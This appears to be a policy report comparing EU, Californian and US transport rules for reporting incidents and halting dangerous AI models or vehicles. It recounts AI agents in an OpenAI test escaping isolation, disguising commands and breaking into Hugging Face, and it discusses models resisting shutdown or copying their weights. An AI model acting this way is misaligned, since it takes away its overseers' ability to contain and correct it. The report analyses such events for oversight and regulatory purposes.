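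| After 165 | The developer refuses, and the Commission begins proceedings for a fine | At least 21 days for the developer to answer the preliminary findings; normally five years from the conduct for the Commission to impose the fine |

The withdrawal request comes five and a half months after the alert. The two-week limit is the only deadline that makes the authorities respond quickly, and the AI Office can meet it by deciding to send a letter. The Office can also push the deadline back, because an alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied any extra information the Office requests.

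The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information, access or a measure, and these talks have no time limit. They could still be the quickest way to a remedy, because if the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In the example, the developer might agree to block all work on industrial control software for customers whose identity it has not checked. If the Commission requests a withdrawal instead, Article 93 contains no rule on what the developer must show before the model may return.

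The Commission can act faster in an emergency. The 2026 regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, but it does not have to test the model first. In the water example, it might act within days, provided it had grounds to think the developer had neglected its duty to reduce systemic risks.

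This power is the closest EU equivalent to the letter that took Fable 5 offline, and it at least requires officials to identify a breach of a published law. However, the regulation does not limit how long an interim measure may last. A developer could also challenge the power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the provisions the Commission cites as its authority for the regulation concern how evaluations are conducted and the procedure for fines.

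### AI systems and the rules postponed in 2026

The Act has separate incident rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, even if they are built on a general-purpose model. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the supervisory authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system probably caused the harm, and no later than two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for anything else. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. The rules for general-purpose models don't require any measure that quickly.

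Articles 79 to 83 set out what national authorities can do. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission has six months to settle the dispute. Otherwise, the measure stands and the other countries must act as well. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, which the Commission's interim power over models does not allow. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as low-risk, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork.

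Cases with several interacting systems may not fit this procedure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes a single event. It cites pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and drove up prices without anyone arranging it. In such a case, a provider could truthfully report that its own system had worked as designed.

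Most companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 73 relies on these rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so few incident reports are likely before the rules apply. The dates for model developers' duties did not change.

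The same amendments gave the AI Office more to supervise. It is now responsible for most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms. A national authority can ask the Office to act on one of these systems, and the Office must reply within four months and explain any refusal.

### The first requests for information

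The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives this date. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for the first requests because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September and called them a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

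One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. A second set, which also asked about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). That approach saves effort, but it means outsiders cannot tell a company that has satisfied the Office from one that is still negotiating.

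OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews first reported this on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the story. The requests may not have been new, since the subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August set of requests on safety.

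The timing of the requests affects how much credit the scientific panel deserves for them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (in Italian) states that the Office sent them on the panel's advice, and dates Virkkunen's meeting with the panel to 9 October. If the requests went out in August, that meeting cannot have prompted them. The experts warned there that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

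By early December 2026, neither the panel had announced a qualified alert nor the Commission a test under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93. Any of these could have happened in private, because the rules do not clearly require the panel to publish its alerts. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security to expect more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. Four months into that year, no corrective order or large fine had been made public.

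A staff shortage may be part of the reason. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, given how much work one case can take. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR and Redwood could examine only part of the Hugging Face breach.

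### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to a legal dispute, because the break-ins happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model or system on the market. Anselm Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees that the Act does not apply to testing. Scannell told Euronews that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service.

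The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. One of its officials told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch also think that OpenAI had to report the breach, but they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

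The Commission's case is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when some of the agents used it, and much weaker for the unreleased prototype behind most of the damage. If a future breach involved only unreleased models, the Commission would have only the weaker argument.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which arguably includes agents operating on the open internet. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that description well. OpenAI could also point out that the attack ended three weeks before the Commission gained its powers. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts have begun to discuss whether the Act should cover the risks of models still in testing.

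Even if the Commission wins this argument, the Act would not have given it an earlier warning of the attack. On the Commission's reading, the Act applied only once the agents had escaped and affected the EU market, so OpenAI had no duty to report the alert of 27 June. OpenAI told the Commission about the breach within about a day of tracing it to its own agents, well inside the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. GovAI points out that the EU rules also do not require an independent investigation after a report. Unless the AI Office uses its power to test the models, it will have to rely on OpenAI's answers to learn about the cause.

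### Expert advice and the power to compel

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office, but it cannot compel a developer to provide information. A third of the panel's members must first authorise a request for information. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it. The panel also depends on the Commission to choose its members and chair, and on the AI Office to help run its secretariat. Members are paid for tasks the Office requests, but apparently not for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

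This dependence matters because the Commission has political reasons to hesitate. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the leading model developers are also American. To avoid another quarrel, the Commission could close an alert within the two weeks, and the experts could not appeal.

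Yet the panel can warn early because it has no power to give developers orders. It may issue an alert on suspicion alone, which is acceptable because the alert imposes nothing on the developer. If 31 experts could order a company to withdraw a model, the company would be entitled to see the evidence, answer it and go to court, and the panel would need the lawyers and procedures that make the later steps so slow. Its members might also hold back a warning until they were certain. The European Parliament and the courts can hold the Commission to account for a bad decision, whereas the experts hold part-time appointments and answer to no electorate.

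A smaller change would reduce the risk that the Commission ignores a sound warning. The AI Office must give reasons when it rejects the panel's request for information or declines a national authority's request to act on an AI system, but not when it closes a qualified alert. The Commission could keep the final decision but be required to have the Office publish its reasons for closing an alert within the same two weeks, leaving out company secrets. Members of the European Parliament and outside experts could then challenge a weak explanation while there was still time to act.

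## California's incident reports and proposed shutdown power

California requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents, but the office that receives the reports cannot order a developer to do anything about them. In November 2026 the state published a plan to add stronger powers, including the power to shut down a dangerous model immediately. Some of the largest AI companies are based in California, so this power would matter well beyond the state.

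### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future rules. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

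Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of these events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

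A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

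A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office does not have to review them. Developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

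The office can pass a report to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. SB 53 does not let the office inspect a model, require a repair or stop anything. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that reports a disaster on time has met its duty under the reporting rules, even if the model that caused the disaster is still running.

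The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. A court could therefore rule on a promise like OpenAI's to halt development of a model at the Critical level, if the promise is in the framework the company publishes under SB 53. The ruling would come long after the breach, and a $1 million penalty is small for such a company.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

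Californian officials said that the July breach of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. The breach does not fit most of the definition of a reportable incident, since nobody stole a model's weights, there were no known deaths or injuries, and no published account suggests damage close to $1 billion. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law's threshold as high and reports that advocates of tighter regulation want to lower it to cover such hackings.

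The provision on deception is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their commands and escaped their isolation, and the exception for tests might not have applied, since nobody had designed the test to provoke the agents into deceiving the company. But evading a control is not the same as deceiving the people who set it, and OpenAI says the agents' tampering did not reach its monitors' logs.

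The outcome probably depends on whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a threshold the law does not quantify. Officials could reasonably say it did not, because the damage was mainly some stolen code and data, though they might say it did because no human had directed the attack. In practice the developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides an event does not qualify, the state may never hear of it.

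In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The attack on Hugging Face had ended four months earlier.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it would leave the same doubt about a similar breach. Developers must report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline makes early action more feasible, but the act does not let the office halt a model. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 is among the seven instruments that Perez lists as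 having a binding requirement on stopping.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to the November report

California nearly adopted stronger rules in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the largest developers to write safety protocols and to be able to shut their models down completely. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and, according to the California Legislature's summary, show the Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request. Several of the largest developers strongly opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, agreeing that safety protocols were needed but warning that the bill could curtail innovation.

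Newsom then convened a group of experts. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group's June 2025 report helped shape SB 53, also written by Wiener. CalMatters describes SB 53 as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state regulatory control.

The break-ins of 2026 changed Newsom's position on outside audits and a means of shutdown, both of which had been in the bill he vetoed. In September he signed two laws on outside checks of AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. A week later, on 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26*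 (State of California, 2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider placing evaluators inside the companies, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Newsom published the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, named in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include Gillian Hadfield, who specializes in designing AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature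 acts on them.

### The proposed emergency order

The plan would first have each large developer prepare a containment protocol with its cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent evaluators would test the protocol regularly. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, they would look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the controls. OpenAI's Control Room might meet part of this requirement for research jobs, but someone outside OpenAI would have to confirm that it works.

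The state could issue an order only if the danger were grave and imminent, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer were unable or unwilling to contain it. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (in Arabic) adds that a complete shutdown would be a last resort, so officials should choose a narrower measure, such as cutting off a model's internet access, if that would remove the danger. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court heard any challenge. The report also says that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable.

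The trigger is stricter than the basis for the federal letter that took Fable 5 offline, which stated no such test. It also allows earlier action than Lieu's bill in Congress, which requires officials to find first that an incident has occurred. But it would be hard to apply to a company that acts too slowly. OpenAI took from 20 to 29 July to shut down every version of its prototype. If any effort by the company ruled out an order, the state would have had to wait. A better test would be whether the company's measures are likely to contain the danger in time.

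*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares shutdown systems for AI with those at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A refinery sensor can compare pressure with a known limit, but no such limit exists for an AI agent that has begun behaving strangely. Officials would therefore often have to judge the danger from incomplete evidence.

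In October, Frazier (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals left it dangerously unclear who would use the power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Governor of California's summary of the new plan gives the power to "the state", but a statute would need to specify who holds it. The Office of Emergency Services has experience of acting at night and on incomplete reports, but the Government Operations Agency will probably know more about the models because it is setting up the system of verification organisations. The law could let the Office issue an order lasting a few days and require the Agency to approve any extension.

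The plan would also let the state require corrective action, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Officials could then require a developer to fix a model before restarting it. To avoid the kind of negotiation that decided when Fable 5 returned, the order would have to state what the developer must show and how soon officials must respond to the evidence. An investigation should follow even if the model never returns, because other companies' systems may have the same fault. The evaluators who approved the developer's safeguards should not lead the investigation, since they may have missed the fault.

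### Where the evidence would come from

The state could judge an emergency properly only if it already knew a good deal about the model, and SB 813 partly meets that need. Newsom's September order told the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete the first steps on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Current law does not require developers to use either.

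Under the November report's proposal, large developers would have to undergo continuing independent evaluation by state-licensed evaluators, who could lose their licences if they lacked independence or technical skill. According to Wiblin, evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. The developer would have to prove that it complied with the safety standards. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing the model further until it did.

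The weak point is who chooses and pays the evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because they want further work. The report suggests the legislature consider having officials assign evaluators to companies, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that it leaves the main questions about selection and payment to legislators. Wiblin also thinks there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth, so early emergency orders might rest on the opinion of a very small team.

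The report's proposals would also expand the incidents that developers must report to include any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The usual deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and the deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk would be 24 hours. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report by 7 July that its agents had seized an internal server. It restarted its tests that day, and the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

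The state would then have had about four days, but few officials would have seen an imminent catastrophe that justified an emergency order. The power to require corrective action fits such a case better. The state could have used it to keep the tests paused until an outside evaluator had checked the isolation, which would have delayed only one set of tests.

Another proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This would let it respond to a trend found through monitoring without waiting for an incident. The proposal depends on a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade by relabelling the work.

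### What a judge would ask of a shutdown order

An American court has already reviewed a sudden order to stop a dangerous technology. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on 33 wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, suspended the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*.

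Feldman accepted that the spill was a disaster and that the law allowed the department to suspend drilling in response to a threat of serious harm. But he faulted the department for inferring from one rig's failure that all the others were dangerous, when nobody yet fully knew why that rig had failed. The department had also not adequately explained why it chose 500 feet or why a narrower measure would not do. Its safety report gave the impression that outside engineers had approved the moratorium, but several of them objected that they had not.

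The government lost an appeal to keep the moratorium in force while the case continued, so on 12 July it withdrew the order and issued another. The new suspension applied to rigs with certain equipment instead of those in water of a certain depth. Officials justified it at much greater length, citing concerns about drilling safety, blowout containment and spill response. They ended it in October, some weeks early, after issuing new safety rules. Feldman later held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction had not forbidden a new order.

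*Hornbeck* applied federal law and would not bind a California court reviewing a state order, but California judges also ask whether an agency's decision is arbitrary or lacks evidence. A judge would look for evidence linking the model to the danger. If agents running on an unreleased prototype had attacked a hospital, the state would need separate evidence to shut down a commercial model from the same company. Evidence that the two models shared a training method might be enough if that method had plausibly caused the behaviour.

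The requirement to use a narrower measure where possible would help the state here, provided officials recorded which measures they considered and why those would have failed. They would also need to report the evaluators' advice accurately. If the evaluators had recommended only cutting off internet access, and officials cited their report to justify a full shutdown, the order would have much the same defect as the drilling moratorium. The evaluators' own words, including any dissent, should therefore accompany the order.

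Letting the order take effect immediately is easier to defend. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a power to close dangerous mines before any hearing, partly because the law set out when inspectors could use it and gave mine owners prompt review afterwards. California's proposal is similar if it means only that filing a challenge does not suspend the order. The drilling moratorium also stayed in force until Feldman ruled. The law would be much harder to defend if the legislature tried to stop judges from suspending even a plainly baseless order.

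Wiblin also expects companies to argue that a shutdown restricts free speech and that California is regulating beyond its borders. The speech argument would be weaker if the order responded to an agent's actions, such as breaking into a server, than if it responded to a chatbot's writing. The argument about borders could be more serious. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. That ruling helps California defend an order to stop offering a model to Californians, but it helps less with an order to stop a training run in a Texan data centre, even though the breaches of 2026 show that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

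Even if a company wins in court, its model may not stay available for long, because the state might issue a new order based on stronger evidence. Feldman's ruling led to a better-reasoned suspension within three weeks, and deepwater drilling barely resumed in the meantime. A new order would be reasonable if the danger is real, but judicial review would then improve the state's reasons more reliably than it would protect the company's revenue.

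### Reactions and the state of legislation

Developers have responded cautiously. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion of independent evaluation. He did not endorse the shutdown power in the statement that CalMatters published. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Before the report appeared, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had urged governments to enact safety and security requirements and support independent assessments. It also called for "harmonized frameworks", which suggests that OpenAI would prefer common rules to a different law in each state.

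Safety advocates are more enthusiastic, at least in the statements that Newsom's office collected for *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), though the office naturally chose favourable ones. Bullock had expected the section on kill switches to be of little use and was "pleasantly surprised". AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI, supports the mix of state standards and independent verification, and wants evaluators to start by monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement. Some critics object that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out harms such as discrimination and job losses. The report's co-authors reply that a working system of auditors would make it easier to test for those later.

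Much now depends on Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but Wiblin points out that this list omits the cap on AI research by AI. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Newsom did not name the lawmakers, but State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom also planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing. The order could speed up hiring and paperwork, but only legislation can create the shutdown power.

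The new legislature meets on 7 December. By default, a law it passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than that share of the seats, though a few defections could block a bill or force changes to it. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority. Newsom has said such a law could take effect immediately, but under the state constitution it would normally take effect about three months after the session ended, unless it also passed as an urgency measure. Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session.

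## Recalls, groundings and safety recommendations in transport

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems in the United States whose makers must report incidents to a regulator that can force a repair. Their mistakes happen on public roads, where other people can see and film them, and the regulator had handled faulty brakes and airbags for decades before it had to deal with driving software. In aviation, one body investigates accidents and recommends changes, while another can ground an aircraft within hours.

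### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since June 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), list the manufacturers and operators that must report. They cover automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's taxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. They also cover "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver keeps watch. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed back control just before the impact.

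A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user is hit or injured. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Other crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report, unless the damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated one.

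The five days start when the company receives an allegation from any source, even an unverified news story. It must send what it knows and correct the report later. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. The order also covers prototypes on public roads, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

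The 2021 order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe an amendment that set a five-day deadline for less serious ones. In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes as well, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which the only notable consequence was that a vehicle was towed. Some observers had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

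The longer deadline probably does little harm, because NHTSA uses the reports mainly to look for patterns and its investigations take months. Dropping Level 2 tow-away crashes from the reports may matter more, because NHTSA needs many cases to see a pattern. The data have other weaknesses. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Manufacturers whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes than their competitors, so a high count may partly reflect better information.

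The order's largest gap is that it doesn't cover near misses. It defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company doesn't have to report when its driverless car runs a red light and narrowly misses a child. NHTSA can still act on such events if it learns about them from someone else.

### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation combines the crash reports with drivers' complaints and manufacturers' records of injuries, property damage and warranty claims. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019 and found that 32,482 needed closer review. It oversaw 966 recalls that year but needed only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions.

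NHTSA officials decide whether to investigate by judging how often a fault occurs and how much harm it could do. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, 18 months for the more detailed engineering analysis that may follow, and eight months for a recall query, which checks whether an earlier recall worked. NHTSA often misses these targets. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that government auditors found that 26 of the 27 investigations they examined from 2018 and 2019 had run late.

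Manufacturers have a stricter duty and must file a recall within five business days of when they knew, or should have known, about a safety defect, according to Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. If a company refuses, NHTSA must reach an initial decision that a defect exists, hear the company's case, reach a final decision and be ready to defend it in court. In April 2023 the agency asked ARC Automotive to recall 67 million airbag inflators, some of which had exploded and sprayed metal fragments. ARC refused, and NHTSA had still not reached a final decision at the start of 2025. Most recalls are therefore voluntary in name, but companies agree to them knowing that NHTSA could try to force a recall.

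NHTSA also does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so the agency has no permit to suspend while it investigates. Some states do require permits for driverless taxis, and California suspended those held by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

### California's suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

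Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The department says the staff showed a video ending with the first stop and did not mention the dragging. It learned about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate vehicles without a driver, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

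Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play it in full but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody described the dragging aloud, although many employees already knew about it. The firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone, but a regulator that has to decide quickly whether taxis are safe is misled whether or not the company intended it.

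Cruise had also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA. It paid a $1.5 million penalty for this in 2024, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage because Cruise could no longer run its main business in its home city. It soon paused driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software behaves after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

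The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the department had the full video. The department set no end date and told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement. It also let Cruise test with a human driver on board, so the company could still develop a repair. The department could suspend Cruise because the company needed a state permit to keep operating, and providing accurate safety information was a condition of that permit. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that misreports an incident risks a fine but can keep its model running.

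### Tesla's recall by software update

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had run into parked emergency vehicles. The agency moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

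In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. The company did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out new software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers who stopped paying attention. Most owners got the update without visiting a garage, but the investigation before the recall had taken 28 months, so the fast update shortened the whole process only slightly.

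In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query because cars with the new software were still crashing and its own tests of them had raised concerns. The agency soon identified at least 20 such crashes. It also objected that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off.

An engineer can test on a bench whether a replacement airbag inflates properly. The Tesla remedy was harder to assess because it was supposed to change how drivers behave, and NHTSA had not specified how attentive they had to become for it to count as a success. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed, since some drivers will ignore any warning. To judge whether it did, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars had travelled on Autopilot before and after the update, which the crash reports do not include.

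### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall stemmed from a software release in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, dates the first known case to 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and corrected software reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

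The cars had hit nobody, so the crash-reporting order did not apply. Much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. The district could not order this because Texas law bars local authorities from regulating automated vehicles. A 2025 law requires operators of driverless vehicles to hold a state authorisation that officials can suspend, but companies did not need one until 2026.

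NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, later asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times and whether it would file a recall for its software fix. On 5 December Waymo agreed to file the recall but not to stop driving at school times, because it believed its recent fixes were good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

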